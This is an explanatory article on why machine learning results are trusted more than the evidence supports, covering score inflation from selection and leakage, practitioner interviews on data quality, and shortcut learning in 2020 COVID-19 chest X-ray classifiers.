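# Why practitioners trust machine learning results more than the evidence supports: defective data, weak tests and limited understanding of learned systems

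## What it means to trust a machine learning result too much

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than being given them by a programmer. Its results are mostly reported as scores, such as the percentage of chest scans a model labels correctly (95%, for example) or the percentage of programming tasks it completes (79%, for example). Practitioners (everyone who builds, evaluates, deploys or professionally relies on such systems, including scientists who use them as a research method) publish papers, buy products and choose research directions based on these scores. Overconfidence in a machine learning result means believing it more strongly or more broadly than the evidence supports. If a model scores 95% on one hospital's scans, someone may be right to conclude that it is that accurate at that hospital, but concluding that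 it is that accurate on scans in general goes beyond what was measured.

The psychology reference entry *Overconfidence* defines the term as being more confident than one deserves to be. It distinguishes overconfidence from confidence and optimism because overconfidence exists only relative to a standard of how sure a person ought to be. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three meanings in research: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly placing oneself above others, and holding a belief with excessive precision. It also reports that people tend to underestimate themselves on easy tasks, so the error can be in either direction. The paper deals with people's judgements of themselves, but its distinctions apply by analogy to judgements of a model. A researcher can expect too high a score, rank a model above a rival that is just as good, or treat a score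 of 85% as exact when a second test might give 81%.

Researchers also call a model overconfident when the probabilities it attaches to its answers are higher than the share it gets right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it rates at 80%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models state how likely their answers were to be right. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, while nearly all the models were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. A model's calibration does not show whether people trust it too much. An engineer who knows about the nine-point gap can allow for it, and researchers can still exaggerate the results of a perfectly calibrated model.

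### From examples to a claim

*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-joking list of warnings for researchers, uses pizza to explain how models are usually built and tested. An engineer wants to predict whether a restaurant's pizza is good. She collects pizzas, has food critics label them, and records features such as dough thickness and type of cheese. She then picks a type of model and trains it, which means that an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions agree with the critics' labels as closely as possible. A flexible enough model can simply memorise the labels, so agreement on the training pizzas proves little. The engineer therefore keeps some pizzas out of training as a test set, and the model's score on them estimates how well it will do on new pizzas. A score of 90% may be reported as "the model matches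 the critics' verdict 90% of the time" or as "the model can tell good pizza from bad", which is a much larger claim.

In research, the claim is usually that one method performs better than another. A benchmark is a fixed public set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems. A baseline is the simpler or older method that a new one has to beat, and leaving it out makes the new method look better than it should. Minhas and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a deep, complex model with 97% accuracy, which looks less impressive when a simple linear classifier reaches 95%.

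The choice of score also matters. If 2% of people have a disease, a classifier that declares everybody healthy is 98% accurate but useless. One alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC describes only ranking, but a hospital also has to pick a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Staff then notice the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. If a model flags 90% of people with the same disease and 10% of those without it, it raises 116 alarms among 1,000 people, and 18 of them are correct.

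A test set also shows only how a model performs on similar data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it is used on, as when the engineer tests on pizzas from Naples and sells the model in Chicago. External validation is a test of the finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in building it, so she would need to test it on pizzas from Chicago first. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. If critics and ordinary customers like different pizzas, a model can predict perfectly what critics like and still fail to find pizza that customers enjoy.

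### Inflation and loss in use

The distance between what someone claims for a model and what the model delivers has two parts:

claimed score − score in use = (claimed score − honest score) + (honest score − score in use)

A model's true score is the average it would get on fresh data of the same kind, tested without mistakes. Suppose a paper reports a score of 92%, but the model would score 86% on fresh scans from the same hospital and scores 75% at a second hospital. The reported score is inflated by six points, and the model loses another eleven at the second hospital.

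Chance, selection and leakage contribute to the inflation of test scores. A small test set may happen to suit the model, or a researcher may try many models and report the best. Leakage is information in training or evaluation that nobody would have in real use, as when scans of one patient are in both the training set and the test set. Distribution shift, a changed target, shortcuts and underspecification contribute to the loss of performance in use. The target changes when users want something other than what the test scored, as with the critics and the customers. Shortcuts are features that predict the label only within the dataset. Underspecification means that many models score alike on the test set but behave differently in use.

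A larger or newer test set from the same source exposes inflation but, whatever its size, cannot reveal the loss in use. Calculating the two amounts requires a single scale throughout, and there may be none if the target changes. For example, nobody can subtract patients' recoveries from accuracy on exam questions. Either amount can also be negative, for instance when wrong answers in the test's answer key lower a good model's score.

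*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares machine learning with social psychology, a field in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Psychologists who run small, noisy studies and publish the effects that reach statistical significance report effects that are too large, because mostly overestimates reach significance in such studies. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they try many settings, data filters and metrics and report the combination that beats the best previous system. Scores vary with the random starting values of training, the way the researcher splits the data and the computing budget. Hullman and colleagues argue that a single score reported without that variation represents the best case, not the expected performance.

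Hullman and colleagues attribute the loss in use to faith in a procedure. Psychologists rely on randomisation and machine learning researchers on the split between training and test data, and each habit can make an unknown look as if it were under control. More harshly, they argue that many claims of performance are impossible to refute. When a claim reports an algorithm's accuracy on a dataset without specifying the population behind it, no new sample can contradict the claim, yet readers treat it as general knowledge. They also see a strength in the field, whose researchers tend to treat an exposed weakness as the next technical problem to solve. Their paper synthesises criticisms from hundreds of others and describes the kinds of error without measuring how common they are.

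For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different one, with some papers using both. Only 31 reported statistical significance, and only 26 included any kind of error bar. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a flagship computer vision conference, reported a significance test. By subtraction, at least 116 of the 195 papers had neither error bars nor test data from another distribution, which left readers little basis for judging whether a result was due to chance or would hold on different data.

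Hutchinson and colleagues do not put this down to carelessness. Conference papers mostly ask whether one learning method is better than another, for which data of the same kind will do, while a buyer needs to know how one model will behave in one setting. Getting from the paper's question to the buyer's takes six assumptions:

- only the consequences of using the model matter;
- the task survives being lifted out of its context;
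- the input no longer matters once the model has made its prediction;
- numbers on a single scale can express the effects on everyone;
- all errors are equally bad;
- the test data represent the data in use.

Distribution shift concerns only the last of these. A model can therefore remain accurate in a new place and still be a poor choice. For example, missing a pedestrian on the pavement lowers accuracy as much as missing one in the middle of the road. The AUROC has a related weakness because it averages over many thresholds, while a hospital will use only one. The counts come from a small sample that the researchers coded among themselves. The counts also measure what papers left out, which may differ from what the writers believed.

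### How picking the best model inflates its score

Selection is the least obvious source of inflated scores because it can occur without a mistake in any single test. Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 200 items. The standard error of a score, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. Any one model's score is a fair estimate, but the highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or 5.3 points here. The best of the twenty will therefore score about 85% on average. That score is real, but a researcher who reports it as the model's accuracy overstates the accuracy by about five points. On 200 new items, the same model would score 80% on average.

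Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that among equally good models the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Keeping it under one point in the example would take about 5,600 items instead of 200. They estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, using the scores of 173 models. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, with an estimated 0.9 points due to selection. That is more than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly chose a winner on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

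The real figures are mostly well below five points, partly because real models differ in ability and partly because their errors are not independent. Two versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, and twenty identical models would give the researcher no extra chances. If the errors in the example correlate at 0.5, the expected excess drops from 5.3 points to 3.7, and at 0.9 it drops to 1.7. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies this to companies that test many versions in private and submit the best. Its reference case comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Users of that site vote between two anonymous answers. (Several of the *Leaderboard Illusion* researchers work at Cohere, which also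 submits models to the site, as they disclose.) In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation, which outsiders cannot observe.

Ordinary chance was the larger problem in the rankings examined. The Open LLM Leaderboard is a public ranking of language models. Of 394 tested claims that one model on it is better than the next one down, only three had statistical support, even before correcting for selection.

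### What people claimed and what they believed

All these corrections apply to scores, but overconfidence is a state of mind. There is both direct and indirect evidence for it.

Excess trust can be measured directly by asking people how accurate they expect a result to be and then checking its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from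 wrong ones.

This measures belief, but only in a narrow setting. The participants were recruited online and mostly had no expertise in the subjects. The researchers also chose to include many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy on the multiple-choice sets was only 55% and 50%. Moore and Healy's work suggests that people overestimate most on hard questions, so the size of the error may not carry over to easier ones.

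The indirect form compares a published claim with a corrected or external result. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the phrase "state of the art" on ten public leaderboards. A reader might expect a state-of-the-art model to lead by a meaningful margin, win on most tasks and stay ahead if a few datasets are removed. At least one of these expectations failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models. This is good evidence of overclaiming but weaker evidence of overconfidence, because Oh infers what readers take the phrase to mean, and experienced readers may discount it as conventional wording.

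Comparisons of this sort have to infer what people believed from what they did, such as when a research group builds on a result or a hospital buys a product. Even then, a failed check does not prove that the original belief was unreasonable, because a careful researcher with sound evidence can still be wrong. It is fairer to ask what the evidence supported at the time and whether a practitioner could have run the check before relying on the result.

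## What practitioners say about checking their data

Practitioners can check a dataset before training on it, so checking the data is their earliest chance to catch a result that will not hold. Most of what researchers know about how people do this comes from interviews. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All were building systems whose errors can seriously harm someone. Nineteen worked in health, ten in food and farming, and others in areas such as lending, road safety and wildlife conservation. Just over half worked at startups.

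Sambasivan and colleagues named the pattern they found a data cascade, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues" that build up technical debt, meaning weaknesses in a system that make later changes harder. Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The researchers sorted the cascades by what triggered them.

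| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A physical world that changes | 54.7% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 43.4% | A model learns from an insurer's past decisions on claims, 10–15% of which were wrong |
| Conflicting rewards for developers and data collectors | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
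| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format without knowing its context, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. For instance, developers of models for detecting eye disease trained them on clean images to get high scores, but in use the models failed when an image had small specks of dust on it.

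### How a cascade gets past the test set

One team in India trained a model on records of past poaching attacks to predict where poachers would strike. The team gave the predictions to patrollers, who objected that the locations were wrong. The developers then worked more closely with the patrollers, and only then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. By that point the error could do damage, because there were few patrollers and sending them to the wrong places would leave other places open to poachers.

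An ordinary test would not have exposed the gap. As Sambasivan and colleagues point out, accuracy, AUROC and similar scores measure how well a model fits the dataset. They don't measure how well it predicts attacks that nobody recorded. To take an invented example, suppose poachers make 1,000 attacks and the records contain 200 of them, all near ranger posts. The team trains the model on 160 of these and tests it on the other 40, and it finds 36, or 90%. If it also finds 90% of all the recorded attacks but only 10% of the 800 unrecorded ones, it finds 180 + 80 = 260 of the 1,000, or 26%. Some of the model's mistakes even raise its test score, because the test data count a place with an unrecorded attack as safe, so predicting no attack there is scored as correct.

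The entire 64-point difference is performance lost when the model was used, and a larger test set from the same records would not reveal it. The patrollers could have revealed the problem, and the team could have consulted them before training the model.

### Credit for models, little for data

The study's title comes from an interviewee in Indian healthcare who was describing which work gets rewarded. New models bring publications, citations and jobs. Careful work on a dataset is slow and hard for an employer to track, and clients were reluctant to pay for it. Some clients expected "magic", meaning a high score with little thought for the data behind it, and some developers responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

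Training added to the problem because courses use small, clean datasets. In practice, 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch, and many said they were unprepared to do so. They also made decisions that called for expertise they lacked, such as which values to correct and which records to discard. Many worked with doctors, farmers or rangers, but mostly to gather data or to find out why something had gone wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues report that developers assumed by default that datasets were reliable and representative.

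The people who collected the data had even less reason to take care. A community health worker in India told a startup founder that her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she did the data work well. Nurses and patrollers often collected data on top of a full job. A few field workers made data up. Paying more did not reliably solve this, since high payments sometimes led collectors to gather too many examples of one kind.

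Poor documentation then hid these problems from later users of the data. Developers who had no record of where and when data were collected had to guess or throw the data away, and the merged datasets of COVID-19 chest images present the same difficulty. One aquaculture team avoided it by keeping detailed field notes. The recorded time of a lunch break later helped the team explain a fault and save a large part of the dataset. The teams with the fewest data cascades worked closely with experts, documented their data and monitored incoming data after deployment. Those teams may also have had more money and time, so it is unclear from the interviews how much these practices helped.

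### Judging data by eye

The interviewees in that study often worked with scarce data and small budgets. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews from a much richer setting, with ten people at Google who worked with the text used to train and evaluate large language models. All ten named data quality as a challenge, and the group treated it as its first priority. All ten judged quality by scanning examples in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle", and another spoke of relying on intuition. Most also wrote their own code to analyse the data, but they had no shared definition of quality to guide it.

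Reading examples is a reasonable way to start because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, but ten examples are very few. If 5% of a dataset is faulty, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten randomly chosen examples contain no fault. If all ten are clean, up to 26% of the dataset could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 random examples without a fault. The first ten rows of a spreadsheet are also unlikely to be a random sample, since files are often sorted by source or date.

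When practitioners check their data may matter more than how much they check. Model developers told Qian and colleagues that they did not look at training data unless the model's outputs surprised them. One explained that his side assumed the data team had fixed everything. Checking only after a surprise catches faults that make a model perform worse than expected but misses those that make it look better. A developer who is pleased with a score that leakage has raised, for example, has no reason to check the data. The faults that remain will therefore tend to be those that inflate results, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees similarly called in experts only after a failure.

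Better tools would help, but may not remove the need for judgement. For *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine learning experts from 13 organisations. The experts regarded manual evaluation as inevitable and thought that improving data requires practical knowledge that is not written down. The aids that Cha and colleagues propose include a measure of data quality that does not depend on a model. Without such a measure, practitioners tend to train a model and judge the data by its score, and the poaching case shows how that can fail.

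### Using a model to find wrong labels

Some teams now ask a model to check the data directly. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical systems, and the rest worked in areas such as telecoms, industrial automation and developing large general-purpose models.

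One engineer's team labels road scenes recorded by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team's automatic checks cannot detect when an annotator has put a lane marking in the wrong place, and there are too many scenes for people to inspect them all. The team therefore trains a first model on the uncorrected labels. For each scene in the dataset, it then calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded label. The team takes an unusually high loss as a sign that the label is wrong, sends those scenes back for correction, and trains again.

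Checking the examples with the highest loss works well for finding scattered labeling mistakes. If annotators misplace 1% of lane markings at random, the model learns mostly from the 99% that are right, so its predictions disagree with the wrong labels and the loss on those scenes is high. But if the instructions lead annotators to put the marking too far to the left on wet roads, the model learns to do the same, so its predictions match the wrong labels and the loss stays low. If one careful annotator places a marking correctly on a wet road, the method will flag that correct label as suspicious. The test score would not reveal the error either if the test labels followed the same instructions.

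Gopinath and colleagues call this problem circularity. The model doing the checking learned from the same kind of labels that it is supposed to check, so it misses the errors those labels share. The problem gets worse when other models produce the labels or the text. A participant who worked on large general-purpose models described "an infinite loop of models training on their own data", with no outside source of truth. Practitioners in the study insisted that people must stay involved in checking. But people would have to check low-loss items too, because the shared errors are among them. One way to find these errors would be to have someone relabel a random sample using different instructions.

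The evidence for circularity comes from a few detailed accounts. Gopinath and colleagues did not count how many wrong labels the method caught or missed. It could still be much better than leaving most scenes unchecked, which was the alternative. The danger is that people will treat a dataset as clean because it passed the check.

Their interviews also contain a close parallel to the poaching records. A severe crash can destroy the equipment in the car that would have recorded it. A product owner said a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which he estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. Checking the labels of the recorded crashes, whether by a person or a model, would not reveal that the others are missing.

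### Larger surveys

In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who had worked on machine learning products, with recruitment starting in November 2024. To manage data quality, 66% said they filled in missing values, but only 50% said they verified that data were accurate and reliable (95% confidence interval 43–57%). The most common reason for dealing with data problems, chosen by 68%, was their possible effect on the model's performance metrics. Missing documentation was a problem for 41%, and incorrect values for 33%.

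Respondents answered only for themselves, and a colleague may have checked the data, so the 50% does not mean that half of all datasets go unchecked. The motive is more telling, because a team that cares about data mainly for the sake of its metrics has little reason to look for faults that don't affect them. The researchers sent the survey to their professional contacts, asked them to pass it on and posted it in online communities. The confidence intervals therefore account for chance but not for who happened to receive the link.

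Data quality is hard to measure by asking people about it. Respondents who worked to represent different groups fairly in their data were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues think that teams adopt such practices where bias is already visible or severe. Teams may also find more bias because they look for it, in which case a team that reports few problems may have looked less.

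*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, found that 70% had encountered problems with a system in operation, most often a decline in the model's performance. The other 30% had either built sturdier systems or watched them less closely. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), survey respondents estimated that, overall, teams monitor fewer than 40% of the models in production. About a third put the share below 20%, and almost a fifth put it at 80% or more. The paper gives an interval of 38.50% to 38.83% around its overall estimate, which is too narrow because, with answers this widely spread, a survey would need roughly 100,000 respondents to justify it.

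### Constraint or overconfidence

All of these studies record what people said about their work, and none compares a practitioner's opinion of a dataset with an independent audit of it. The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described at least one cascade. The researchers had chosen the interviewees for their high-stakes work and asked them about the effects of bad data. The share of projects that fail because of bad data could be far lower. The study also leaves out cases in which a team neglected its data and nothing went wrong, since a cascade by definition ends badly.

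Practitioners often seem to check little of their data because they lack the time or means to check more, which is not overconfidence if they limit their trust in the results accordingly. Sambasivan and colleagues found that their interviewees knew data quality matters, but some said they had to work with whatever data they had. The Google practitioners admitted to confirmation bias and stressed that scanning spreadsheets was their own habit, not best practice. The lidar engineer knew that nobody could inspect every scene. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), based on 37 interviews, similarly traced most quality problems to unsuitable tools, organisational difficulties or limited knowledge.

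Overconfidence is clearest where work passes from one group to another. The data team knows which checks it skipped, but the developer who receives the dataset assumes that everything has been fixed, and the client sees only a score. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams could explain their own stage, but nobody was responsible for data quality across the whole process. The final claim can then be much stronger than the evidence, even though each person was candid about their own part.

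No one has measured how often this happens. Researchers could test it directly by asking people who rely on a dataset to estimate the share of wrong labels in it, and then having outsiders relabel a random sample. If the estimates were about right, the poor checking described in these interviews would mostly reflect a lack of time and money.

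## Classifiers for COVID-19 on chest images

In early 2020, hospitals needed to quickly identify patients with COVID-19. The standard laboratory test, RT-PCR, could be slow and was sometimes in short supply. Hospitals already had X-ray machines and CT scanners, which combine many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body. Researchers in many countries therefore trained models to detect the disease on chest images.

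Scores published up to July 2020 for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were commonly above 95%, whatever the metric, according to *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022). COVID-Net, one of the first models, had an accuracy of 93.3%, and 98.9% of its positive results for COVID-19 were correct. Two other models separated COVID-19 from everything else with accuracies of 98.08% and 98.75%.

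Radiologists did much worse in a study that Pedrosa and colleagues cite, in which four radiologists read 508 X-rays. Their sensitivity, the share of infected patients they identified, was 55% up to two days after diagnosis and 79% after more than 11 days. Between the same two periods, their specificity, the share of uninfected patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% to 70%.

Most people with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray, although a model may pick up signs that people miss. Suppose that 60% of infected patients have X-rays that can't be distinguished from those of uninfected patients, and that a model recognises the other 40% perfectly. Its AUROC will be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The patients in the 2020 datasets were probably sicker than average, so higher scores were possible, but a score of 0.99 was a reason to check whether the model was using something in the images other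 than signs of COVID-19.

### Positive and negative cases from different hospitals

Few images of COVID-19 were publicly available, so researchers combined images from whatever sources they could find. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of the period. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, which held 408 X-rays from 262 patients, taken from websites and from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, an older collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single hospital in the United States.

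An image's collection was therefore enough to determine its label. The collections differed in many ways unrelated to disease, such as the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side, the patient's position and the brightness of the image's edges. A model could use any of these differences as a shortcut. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an X-ray came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.9997.

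An invented example shows how this can inflate a test score. Hospital A supplies 500 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, and hospital B supplies 500 X-rays of patients without it. Technicians at A mark the patient's right side with an "R" in a square, and technicians at B use an "R" in a circle. The researchers train a model on 400 images from each hospital and test it on the remaining 200. The rule "a square means COVID-19" classifies all 200 correctly, while a rule based on the lungs classifies 75% correctly. The model learns the square rule because training favours whatever reduces errors.

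The researchers then test the model at hospital C on 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients. Technicians there always use circles, so the model classifies all 200 patients as uninfected.

| Test | Accuracy of the marker rule | Accuracy of the lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (hospitals A and B) | 100% | 75% |
| External (hospital C) | 50% | 75%, if the signs of disease look the same there |

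The marker rule has an AUROC of 0.5 at hospital C. Its accuracy there would be higher if fewer patients were infected, but it would still miss every infected patient.

The remedy is to collect both positive and negative cases at every hospital, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. If half of each hospital's images are positive, the marker rule is only 50% accurate on the internal test and the lung rule scores higher. A little mixing does not help much. If 90% of hospital A's images are positive and 90% of hospital B's are negative, the marker rule is still 90% accurate.

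### Children, duplicates and doubtful labels

Age provided another shortcut. Of the 62 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined closely, 16 took their control group from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, commonly without mentioning the children's age. The patients with COVID-19 were adults. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) write in *DC-Check* that this turned a COVID-19 detector into a detector of adults and children. A model can tell adults from children by the size of the chest alone. In a hospital for adults, such a model would label every patient as infected, including those who were not.

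Merging datasets created a different problem, duplicate images. Roberts and colleagues use the name "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The creators of one such dataset combined several sources without realising that one of them already contained another. If copies of an X-ray end up in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by remembering the image, a form of leakage. Duplicates can also spoil an external test. The researchers behind one of the 62 papers claimed to have validated their model on outside data, unaware that the outside dataset included both of the datasets they had trained on.

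Possible duplication of images across public datasets makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. COVIDx, a widely used dataset, merges five collections. *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays* tested a model on three of these collections in turn, each time training it on the other four, and reported accuracy between 90.9% and 94.6%. This is a better test than a random split, but it is external only if the held-out collection shares no images with the other four. Roberts and colleagues consider duplication across such public sources highly likely.

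The labels were also uncertain, because anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories and nobody guaranteed that the patients had a confirmed infection. Random labelling mistakes usually lower a model's test score, but they may not if the model can use a shortcut. If 50 of the 500 patients from hospital A never had COVID-19, the square marker would still match all 500 labels, and a model that relied on it would score 100%.

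In some studies the labels came from radiologists' readings of the images, so a model could score well by agreeing with the radiologist, whether or not the patient had the virus. RT-PCR results are more reliable labels, but a negative result does not rule out infection, and most papers did not record the time between the test and the scan. Many papers also compared their model with RT-PCR. When RT-PCR supplies the labels, a model that correctly identifies a case the test missed is marked wrong, so its accuracy cannot show that it is better than the test.

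Missing information about patients made all these faults harder to see. Of the 62 papers, 37 used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, and 26 of those did not report the demographics of their training and test groups, so readers could not tell whether the controls were children. Information about how technicians took the X-rays matters too. They normally take them from back to front, but from front to back when patients are too ill to move, so a model can learn to recognise the direction and use it as a sign of severe illness.

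Readers also need to know how many patients the images came from. *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* describes a CT model built at a hospital in Wuhan from 46,096 images of 106 patients, about 435 images each. The model classified 98.85% of images correctly, but 95.24% of patients. Images of one patient resemble one another, so a model tested on patients it was trained on may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Roberts and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how they kept images of the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets.

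### A review of the 2020 literature

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints dated between 1 January and 3 October 2020 that described models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest images. They found 2,212, judged 415 relevant from the title and abstract, and kept 320 after reading the full texts. They excluded 258 of these because the methods were not documented well enough to reproduce, which left 62 (61 in the preprint of the review). They concluded that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. Most of the papers had not been peer reviewed, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* page.

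The reviewers rated the risk that flaws in each study's choice of patients, model features, labels or analysis had distorted its results. In 55 of the 62 papers the risk was high in at least one of these areas, and in the other seven it was unclear in at least one. Forty-eight papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, including the one that had reused its own training data.

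Roberts and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence but did not run the models on new patients, so they could not say how far each score would fall. A badly documented model may still work, and they acknowledge that their filter removed several high-quality papers from leading journals. Some of their criteria were also strict. On one question, they rated any model trained on fewer than 500 positive images as at high risk of bias, while admitting that it is difficult to know in advance how many images a deep learning model needs. These limitations of the review do not support the claims of near-perfect detection, because researchers who make such claims have to supply the evidence for them.

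### Testing the models at another hospital

DeGrave and colleagues measured the loss directly. Researchers had mostly published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the team followed the instructions to train its own on the first dataset. They tested these models on X-rays held back from that dataset and on a second dataset they built from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several.

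Pedrosa and colleagues report that the model's AUROC was 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external one. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the model's predictive performance. They appear to be measuring from 0.5, the AUROC of a model that guesses. The model was 0.492 above that level on the internal test and 0.26 above it on the external one, whereas halving the full 0.992 would leave it at about chance. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, wrote that accuracy had fallen by half, which is a different claim.

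DeGrave and colleagues tested several possible causes of this fall other than shortcuts. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning irrelevant details, lost just as much performance. A positive label could also have meant different things in the two datasets, since images from scientific papers usually show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region but from different years and partly different hospitals, which was evidently enough to create shortcuts.

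To find out which features the models used, the researchers produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges and corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers also used neural networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, so the X-rays did contain real signs of disease that a model could learn. They also frequently added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

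DeGrave and colleagues then edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which is about a millionfold increase in the odds. The odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. Each edit involved only one or two images, but the edits show that the markers and shoulders changed the model's output, which a saliency map can only suggest.

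Even the external score of 0.76 may overstate how well the models detect COVID-19, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray just as well in new hospitals, where either can also be related to COVID-19. An external test reveals only the shortcuts that stop working, so a model can pass one without recognising the disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

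### How much blame the researchers deserve

The researchers were working in an emergency with very little data, and some acknowledged the problem at the time. In August 2020, Che Azemin, Hassan and colleagues called the robustness of models built on the few public images "questionable" in *COVID-19 Deep Learning Prediction Model Using Publicly Available Radiologist-Adjudicated Chest X-Ray Images*. They trained their own model on other X-rays with similar findings and kept the confirmed COVID-19 cases for testing. Researchers who shared their image collections also allowed others to find the flaws in them. Sharing code was less common. Researchers released it for 13 of the 62 papers, and included the trained model's parameters for seven of those.

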